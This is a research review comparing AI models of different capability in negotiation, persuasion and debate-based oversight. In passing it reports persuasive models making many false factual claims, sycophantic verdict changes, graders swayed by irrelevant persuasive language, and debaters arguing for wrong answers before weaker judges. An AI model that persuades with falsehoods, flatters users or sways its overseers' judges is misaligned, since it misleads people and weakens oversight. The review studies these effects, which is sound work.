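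Another comparison used the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times.

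The differences in price and in the number of deals were statistically significant. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Anthropic warns that the main price estimates could be too high, because it assigned the agents at random but not the deals. Opus may have been better at spotting good opportunities as well as at haggling.

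How people told their agents to negotiate mattered much less than which model the agent used. Sellers who asked for an aggressive approach got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After correcting for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly increase sales or reduce what buyers paid either. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

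The experiment compared only two models, and the participants were volunteers from the company that makes both, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues. One participant told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Agents working for businesses that compete hard for money might produce a larger gap, or might face safeguards that narrow it.

### Larger gaps and larger purchases

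In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to make no deal.

The researchers calculated each seller's total profit by adding up the sale price minus the wholesale cost over all its completed sales, then divided it by the profit of the worst seller, GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. Total profit depends on both the price of each sale and the number of sales completed. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but closed too few deals to lead, while GPT-3.5 closed many deals at very thin margins.

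Large ratios like these can come from fairly small differences in price. Zhu and colleagues also compared seven pairings on 39 negotiations that all of them had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |
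| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |

One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discount between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, the seller would make about $3,750. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the profit would fall to about $715. The price is only 12% lower, but the profit is 81% lower, because most of the price covers the car's wholesale cost. A buyer who used GPT-3.5 against DeepSeek-R1 would save about $800 instead of $1,650.

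GPT-3.5 is about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, so these differences reflect more than a modest capability gap. The two Qwen models are a better test because they belong to the same family and one has twice as many parameters as the other. Against DeepSeek-R1, the larger model got two percentage points more off the price as a buyer and gave away two points less as a seller. Zhu and colleagues found the same trend across six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, when the models negotiated with one another and when they faced DeepSeek-R1.

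A model's general capability predicted its negotiation results better than its size did. Zhu and colleagues combined each model's discounts and profits into a single negotiation score. It correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only at 0.53 with the number of parameters. Both correlations are based on a handful of models, and some of the parameter counts are third-party estimates.

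The choice of seller affected the average discount far more than the choice of buyer did. Switching between buyers changed it by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while switching between sellers changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Zhu and colleagues didn't test why. One possible reason is that only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so the outcome depended mainly on how well the seller's agent defended the gap between cost and retail price. In Project Deal, which had no wholesale costs or official retail prices, a better agent was worth about the same to a buyer as to a seller, so the large imbalance is probably specific to this experiment.

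### What decides the division

Liang and Xu also tested unequal agents, by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the share of the surplus that went to the buyer, the shop:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 as seller | GPT-5-mini as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 got 64.8% of the surplus as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer. Its average share was 59%, about 1.4 times the weaker model's. Unequal pairs created about as much total surplus as equal ones, so the gap mainly affected how the surplus was divided.

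Upgrading the seller from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained the seller 14 points against the strong buyer and 7 against the weak one. Upgrading the buyer gained the buyer 10 points against the weak seller but only 3 against the strong one. The seller's model again mattered more, though by much less than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing.

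Patience had a larger effect than capability. In these experiments, patience is the fraction of its value that a profit keeps if the deal takes one more round. At 0.9, a dollar falls to 90 cents, and at 0.4 it falls to 40 cents. An impatient negotiator loses more by refusing an offer, so the other side can offer less. Across the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus when only the buyer was patient, and about 26% when only the seller was. That is a difference of about 40 points, compared with 17 points from swapping which model bought and which sold.

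The factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Of that explained variation, they attribute 90% to patience and 8% to the model's tier. The other 85% of the total variation reflects differences between models within a tier, chance and anything else the analysis left out. These figures come from the main experiment, where both sides used the same model, so they can't measure the effect of a capability gap between them.

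The models also responded less to patience than theory predicts. When the buyer was very impatient and the seller was patient, perfectly rational play would have given the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but models playing against copies of themselves gave the buyer 40%. When the positions were reversed, the buyer got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. This tendency towards even splits limits how much a negotiator can gain from any advantage, and it may help explain why most models' negotiation ratings in SOCIALGYM were so close.

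An agent's owner can put any level of patience in the prompt, whether or not it is the owner's real one. When delay moderately reduced the owner's payoff, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt said they were more patient than the owner really was. Both agents saw the stated number and treated it as true. A wary opponent might doubt it, as with false announcements in repeated games.

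For some models, bargaining style mattered about as much as capability. In 1,440 negotiations between the three companies' flagship models, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57% of the surplus across the buyer and seller roles, GPT-5.2 averaged 49% and Qwen3-Max 44%. Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller. In its reasoning, it passively added a margin to its costs, while Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus.

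Liang and Xu's results show that a model's position in its maker's range is a poor guide to how it will bargain against another company's model. They conclude that the advantage of a more capable model doesn't carry over from one company's models to another's, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They grouped models by each company's own product range and didn't measure the three flagships' capability on a common scale, so the differences between the flagships could reflect both style and ability.

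Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found no improvement from better models. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house that the seller valued at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, while GPT-4.1-nano reached $228,500. But each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so a poor result for the seller was a good one for the buyer. The experiment shows that these models often reach lopsided deals, but it provides little evidence of what a better model would gain from a worse one.

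### Better information and better reasoning

A negotiator can also gain an advantage by knowing something the other side doesn't. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of information by using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on both sides and varying only what each side knew.

The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. The researchers randomly chose how much each side cared about each term. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities and advice to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most. Scores ran from 0, for a deal worth the same to the agent as walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

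| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss might be. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations counted as zero, the buyer would have gained nothing overall and the seller would have lost more. Either way, the list didn't help the seller. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

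The informed agents understood the list. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. Some buyers identified the seller's top priorities before either side made an offer.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that when an agent changed its offer in a way it thought the other side would like, the new offer usually brought it no closer to its own top priorities, or moved it further from them. A good negotiator would have asked for something valuable in return. Sellers in particular seemed to treat the buyer's wishes as a list of things to provide. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

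Final prices depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers tried to improve the bargaining by making agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Agreements came no closer to the best possible deals, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In a repeat of both experiments with DeepSeek-R1, giving the seller information again helped mainly the buyer.

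The prompts may have encouraged some of this generosity by telling the agents that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. Even so, the results show that an information advantage is of little use to an agent that can't turn it into better offers.

The list in this experiment covered preferences, and using it well means trading several terms against one another over many turns. Using the other side's limit takes much less skill, because a negotiator can make an offer just inside it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of exploitation among the risks of letting AI agents deal with one another. Zhu and colleagues observed it in car and property sales. Some sellers asked for the buyer's budget early on, and many buyers revealed it despite instructions not to. The sellers then raised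 their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

A capability gap can therefore create an information gap. All but the strongest models overpaid to some degree. When selling, several of the small models in Shah and colleagues' experiment also revealed the lowest price they would accept. But stronger models reveal their limits too. In Project Deal's all-Opus market, the agent that eventually paid $65 for the broken bike had advertised that it had up to $100 to spend.

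### Intelligence and negotiation in people

Among people, intelligence seems to help more with creating a surplus than with claiming a share of it. Barry and Friedman tested graduate management students in two simulated negotiations. Cognitive ability made no difference when the students bargained over a fixed amount, but when there was room for joint gains, pairs with higher cognitive ability achieved markedly more in total.

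*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013), a meta-analysis, or statistical combination of earlier studies, found that cognitive ability predicts negotiation outcomes, as do emotional intelligence and many personality traits. This challenged researchers' long-held belief that individual differences of any kind had little effect on negotiation.

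Cognitive ability appears to have a small effect on joint gains. *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) lists four earlier studies that measured this effect, all with small positive results. In the paper's own experiment, 130 people negotiated an employment contract in pairs, with real money at stake. On two of the contract's eight terms, one side's gain was the other's loss, and on two others both sides wanted the same thing. The remaining four mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading them. General mental ability predicted neither the pair's total nor how much each person got. The experiment was too small to detect weak effects reliably, so it doesn't contradict the earlier studies.

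People who were better at recognising emotions achieved higher joint gains, but the clearest individual benefit went to the person they were negotiating with. This resembles the result for informed sellers in the car experiment. Understanding what someone wants makes it easier to satisfy them, but a negotiator needs another skill, or a stronger wish to win, to profit from that understanding.

Intelligence may help more with dividing money in very simple games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* reports that people who answered more mathematics questions correctly earned more in this game. But they also insisted on larger minimum offers, which can only reduce a player's own payoff in a single game.

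The gap between AI models may be easier to see than the gap between people, partly because the models differ more. The people in these experiments were mostly students, who are probably more alike in ability than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. AI agents also make errors that people seldom make in such tasks, such as agreeing to a price above their budget, and avoiding these errors is a large part of a better model's advantage. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in nearly 12% of negotiations and DeepSeek-R1 in under 2%.

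### Whether the losing side notices

Unlike a chess player, who knows who won the game, a negotiator sees only the agreed price and has no direct way of knowing what a better negotiator would have got. If a deal leaves both sides better off, the side with the smaller share may be quite satisfied.

In Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate how fair individual deals were. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants' satisfaction with the deals made for them was about 0.2 points higher for Opus on another seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

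The participants also ranked their complete results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Twenty-eight had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance would often produce. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant. People may still have noticed a moderate difference, but it is unlikely that the difference was obvious to nearly everyone.

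People may also have cared more about which items they got than about saving a few dollars. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which probably wasn't worth much to him at any price. With such varied purchases, a 20% difference in price is hard to spot, even for people who can compare four sets of results instead of the one a customer would see in an ordinary market.

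## How persuasion changes with the strength of the persuader and the listener

Persuasion succeeds only if the listener's opinion changes, which a negotiated deal doesn't require. Researchers studying human listeners usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those who heard the persuader with a control group who didn't. If the listeners average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. An effect of that size could come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean 10% of people switched sides.

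Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and measure how an argument changes the probability of each answer. If the model says yes in two tries out of ten before reading the argument and nine out of ten after, the shift is 0.7. Other studies ask the model to pick a point on a scale, as they would a person.

### People in conversation with models of different sizes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, discussed it with an AI model that argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two turns and still be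 paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers compared 17 models by how much computation was used to train them. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 64,000 times as much as the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13.

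Models also differ in their post-training, which teaches a model that can already predict text to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The researchers therefore gave many of the open models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, the gain was slightly larger, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation. Llama 3 70B took about nine times as much computation as Llama 3 8B, so it should be about 1.7 points more persuasive.

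Ten times the computation gives a model only a small advantage in persuasion, adding about a sixth to the average effect of 9.4 points across the experiments. Suppose two models each talk to a randomly chosen person, and the model that moves its listener further wins. If we assume that individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the model with ten times the computation would win about 52% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would still win less than 55%. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments, the same advantage in computation gave an expected score of 78%.

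### Post-training and other ways to persuade

Among models post-trained by their own developers, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in scale was only 0.32 points, compared with 1.59 overall. The plausible range, −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and the overall estimate, so the result doesn't show that scale has no effect on these models.

The effect of scale is hard to isolate because each company post-trains its models differently and keeps most of the details secret. Post-training can matter a lot. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although both are probably the same size. Grok-3 moved opinion by 9.1 points with an estimated 12 times GPT-4o's computation. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the older one. By the fitted line, a model would need more than 100 times the computation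 to gain that much from scale alone.

The newer GPT-4o may also have been more capable in general. The comparison therefore shows that scale is a poor guide to how persuasive a commercial model is. It doesn't show that general capability is also a poor guide, because the experiments didn't measure capability separately.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

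| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message | 2.9 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, developers' own models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The reward model in the table is a separate model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had an estimated 50 times the training computation. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made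 no clear difference.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. Across the different instructions researchers gave the models, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Many of these claims were false. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making false claims doesn't seem to have helped in itself, because Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when told to make things up. If persuasion depends largely on producing many relevant claims quickly, a small model can do much of what is needed, which may be why scale adds so little.

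A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. But the researchers paid participants, and without payment, few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so the results may not apply to the far more capable models of late 2026.

### Comparisons across studies

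*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) also found no clear difference between weaker and stronger models. It combined seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were more persuasive than the humans by 0.02 standard deviations of people's responses, which is indistinguishable from zero.

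The comparison between model families was much less precise. Relative to human persuaders, the GPT-3 family did 0.06 standard deviations worse than the GPT-4 family (plausible range 0.25 worse to 0.12 better), and the Claude 3 family did 0.10 worse than GPT-4 (0.30 worse to 0.10 better). If a standard deviation is again 20 points on a 100-point scale, these estimates could be off by about four points either way. The meta-analysis could therefore easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the British experiments.

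Hölbling and colleagues also had trouble separating the effect of the model from the effect of how each study used it. Every study of GPT-3 models used a single written message, while every study of Claude used a conversation. When they corrected for format and topic, GPT-3 models came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models. But the correction estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and they warn that it may have fitted noise.

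### Models persuading other models

When the listener is also a model, researchers can hold one side fixed and change the other. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models argue for claims from online debates and earlier persuasion studies. All seven faced the same listener, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the listener's average shift towards the persuader's position.

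| Persuader | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The strongest models were clearly more persuasive, especially when they could reply to the listener. But Llama 3.3 70B was barely more persuasive than Llama 3.1 8B, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. The large gains came from leading commercial and reasoning models, which differ from the small models in training as well as size. This fits the results with people, where post-training could matter more than a large increase in scale.

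Longer exchanges probably helped the stronger models because these models had more to say. The larger models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversation went on, which suggests that they were finding new arguments. Reinforcement learning that rewarded shifting the listener's view also helped a small model, raising Llama 3.2 3B's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the 8B model without this training.

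After a single message, the choice of listener mattered even more than the choice of persuader. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48, although the three listeners are about the same size. Even the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. After three rounds, however, the choice of persuader mattered more than the choice among these listeners.

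### When small and large models disagree

In an ordinary team of AI agents, each agent starts with its own answer. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those answers conflict. Seven models judged whether short texts were positive or negative and whether remarks were sarcastic, and they answered yes-or-no common-sense questions. Each model gave a label and an explanation. The researchers then showed it its earlier answer alongside another model's opposite label and explanation, and asked it to decide again. They repeated each step ten times per text and measured how much the probability of the other model's label rose.

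Models were easily persuaded, with most shifts above 0.5. Even models that had answered consistently beforehand still shifted. Before persuasion, Gemma 27B gave the same label all ten times for 99.95% of the texts in the sarcasm test, yet its average shift was 0.89. The results varied about twice as much between listeners as between persuaders.

Larger models looked more persuasive on average, but mostly because they were good at persuading copies of themselves. A model can disagree with its copy only on texts it labels inconsistently, so the listener in these pairs is always unsure. When large and small models of the same family were paired, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones. Only the Qwen family showed a clear size advantage, as its 7B model had little influence on its 72B model.

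Small models provoked stronger backfire, in which the listener gives its original answer more consistently after hearing the other side. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that listeners take a poor explanation as a sign that they were right. Backfire occurred in only 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task. It can occur only where the listener's original answers varied, because a model that gave the same label ten times out of ten can't become more consistent.

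Further tests with two large models offer some support for this explanation. In the sarcasm test, Llama 70B shifted Qwen 72B's answers by only 0.13 and often backfired, making Qwen hold its original answer more firmly. When the researchers removed both models' explanations and left only the labels, the shift rose to 0.53 and most of the backfire disappeared. The shift rose further, to 0.76, when they kept Llama's explanation and removed Qwen's own earlier answer. Llama's argument seems to have failed in the original test because Qwen had its own argument to weigh against it, since Llama's argument didn't cause the resistance by itself.

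Better explanations were more persuasive, whichever model they were attributed to. The researchers swapped the answers of Llama 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so each model saw its own reasoning presented as the other's. Both still gave more weight to the reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, a newer model with less than a third as many parameters as Llama 70B.

### How much ability a listener needs

A more capable listener should be better at spotting bad arguments, which makes it harder to persuade, but also better at understanding good ones, which makes it easier to persuade. Listeners of middling ability could therefore be the easiest to persuade.

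Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind Cheng and You's experiment, helps explain why. It deals with persuaders who can't lie but can choose what evidence to produce. In the standard example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor orders an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it reports guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A report of guilt is therefore right half the time, so the judge convicts all 60.

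A judge who couldn't understand the report would still put the probability of guilt at 30% and convict nobody. A judge who could find out the truth independently would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor does best with a judge who understands the report but has no other way to learn the truth.

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, tested how well four Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters could persuade one another. The models played invented characters, such as a Ghanaian fisherman, and answered five questions about a claim before and after reading another model's argument. The 7B model changed its answers the most, while the 14B model hardly changed them. Larger persuaders were about as persuasive as smaller ones, and sometimes slightly less so. Roy suggests that the 7B model could follow a complex argument but lacked firm enough views to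 resist it.

The evidence for the lower end of this pattern is weak. Roy's measure records how much the answers changed but not in which direction, so a model that became more hostile to the claim would also count as persuaded. Roy also calls the 1.8B model somewhat persuadable within the Qwen family but ranks it among the most resistant of all nine models. Phi-3-mini, another small model, was the most persuadable of the nine by this measure.

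*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides a better test, with AI models judging 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. In the main experiment, the AI judges read opposing arguments from two different models. If argument quality made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. In a further experiment, the judges first decided a case without arguments, then decided it again after reading one argument for the side they had ruled against.

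| AI judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdicts that changed when the arguments swapped order | Verdicts that changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 62% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
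| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |

In the first column, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3 Pro look almost equally hard to sway, but apparently for opposite reasons. Gemini kept to its own view of the case regardless of the arguments it read. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict more than half the time when only the order of the arguments changed, so it probably couldn't tell which was stronger. When it read only one argument, it usually agreed with it.

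The small judges therefore needed little ability to be swayed by a single argument, but more to prefer the better of two. The powerless judge in the prosecutor example doesn't change its mind because it ignores evidence it can't understand, whereas a small language model often accepts whatever it has just read. Roy's smallest model may have been too weak even to be swayed in this way, but the results are too inconsistent to tell.

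Not every small model fits this account. Qwen3-8B had a steady preference for one side in most cases, so Suttle and Lillis think it may really be harder to persuade than Qwen3-32B. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another small model, reasoned before answering, it favoured the stronger advocate about as often as Qwen3-32B did.

Greater ability also doesn't guarantee resistance to persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were not reliably harder to sway with irrelevant persuasive language when grading incorrect mathematics. Resistance can vary even within one model. In the legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the case afresh with one opposing argument, but 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree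 with the user that models can pick up in post-training.

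## When a weaker judge decides between stronger debaters

Someone who hears only one side of an argument has little protection against a more capable persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own answer, AI models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, which gives the persuader an opponent. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides which answer is right. Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check directly.

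The Elo formula helps explain why a weaker judge might still choose correctly between stronger debaters. Suppose debaters have ratings for how well they persuade a particular judge. Only the difference between ratings counts, so making both debaters 300 points more persuasive doesn't change either one's chance of winning. The debater arguing for the truth may still have an advantage, for example because false claims are easier to catch in a contradiction. If that advantage is 200 points and the debaters are otherwise equally persuasive, the judge picks the right answer 76% of the time.

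A capability gap between the judge and the debaters therefore doesn't necessarily favour the false answer. But the judge must understand enough for the truth to affect the verdict, or the verdict will be no better than chance. A gap between the two debaters is a separate danger, because the stronger one may be arguing for the wrong answer.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judge couldn't. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The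 adviser's answer was wrong half the time.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the advisers were, for instance by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and send the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. We would expect this if opposing debaters cancel out each other's skill and no one counters a lone consultant.

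Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. On the three tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, debate also made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was unaided. But all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

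The benefit of debate mostly disappeared on text questions that the judge could see in full, such as mathematics and logic problems. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right 84% of the time on these questions. The judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opposing debater, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

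### Why a hidden text differs from greater ability

A hidden text gives debaters facts that the judge lacks, but it doesn't make them more capable. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge could be the same model as the debaters. It couldn't answer from its own knowledge, but it could understand a quotation as well as they could, and it knew that the quotation was real. A less capable judge, by contrast, may have all the facts and still be unable to tell whether an argument about them is sound.

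Much of the judge's accuracy came from the verified quotations. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much higher when they could only quote than when they could do both.

Khan and colleagues also tried debate with a real capability gap and no hidden text. GPT-4 debated questions from general benchmarks, and Claude 2, a weaker model, judged. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone, and the researchers suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. Debaters can also be too weak, as GPT-4 often was on very hard science questions, where it lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively for the right answer.

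### Checking a visible answer

More recent models can do better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree, so neither had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. Consultancy had no critic.

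They scored the judges by macro-F1, which unlike accuracy doesn't reward a judge for approving everything. For the verdict "correct", precision (P) is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the correct solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. But its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

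| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Debate's lead over consultancy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.014 |
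| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.002 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which pairings benefited. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about nine percentage points more problems than their judges, but debate helped only the judge paired with Qwen.

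A better predictor was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the three successful pairings it could, and the judge's score with debate came within about three percentage points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic was little or no better than the judge, so it could not help much. The pattern is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

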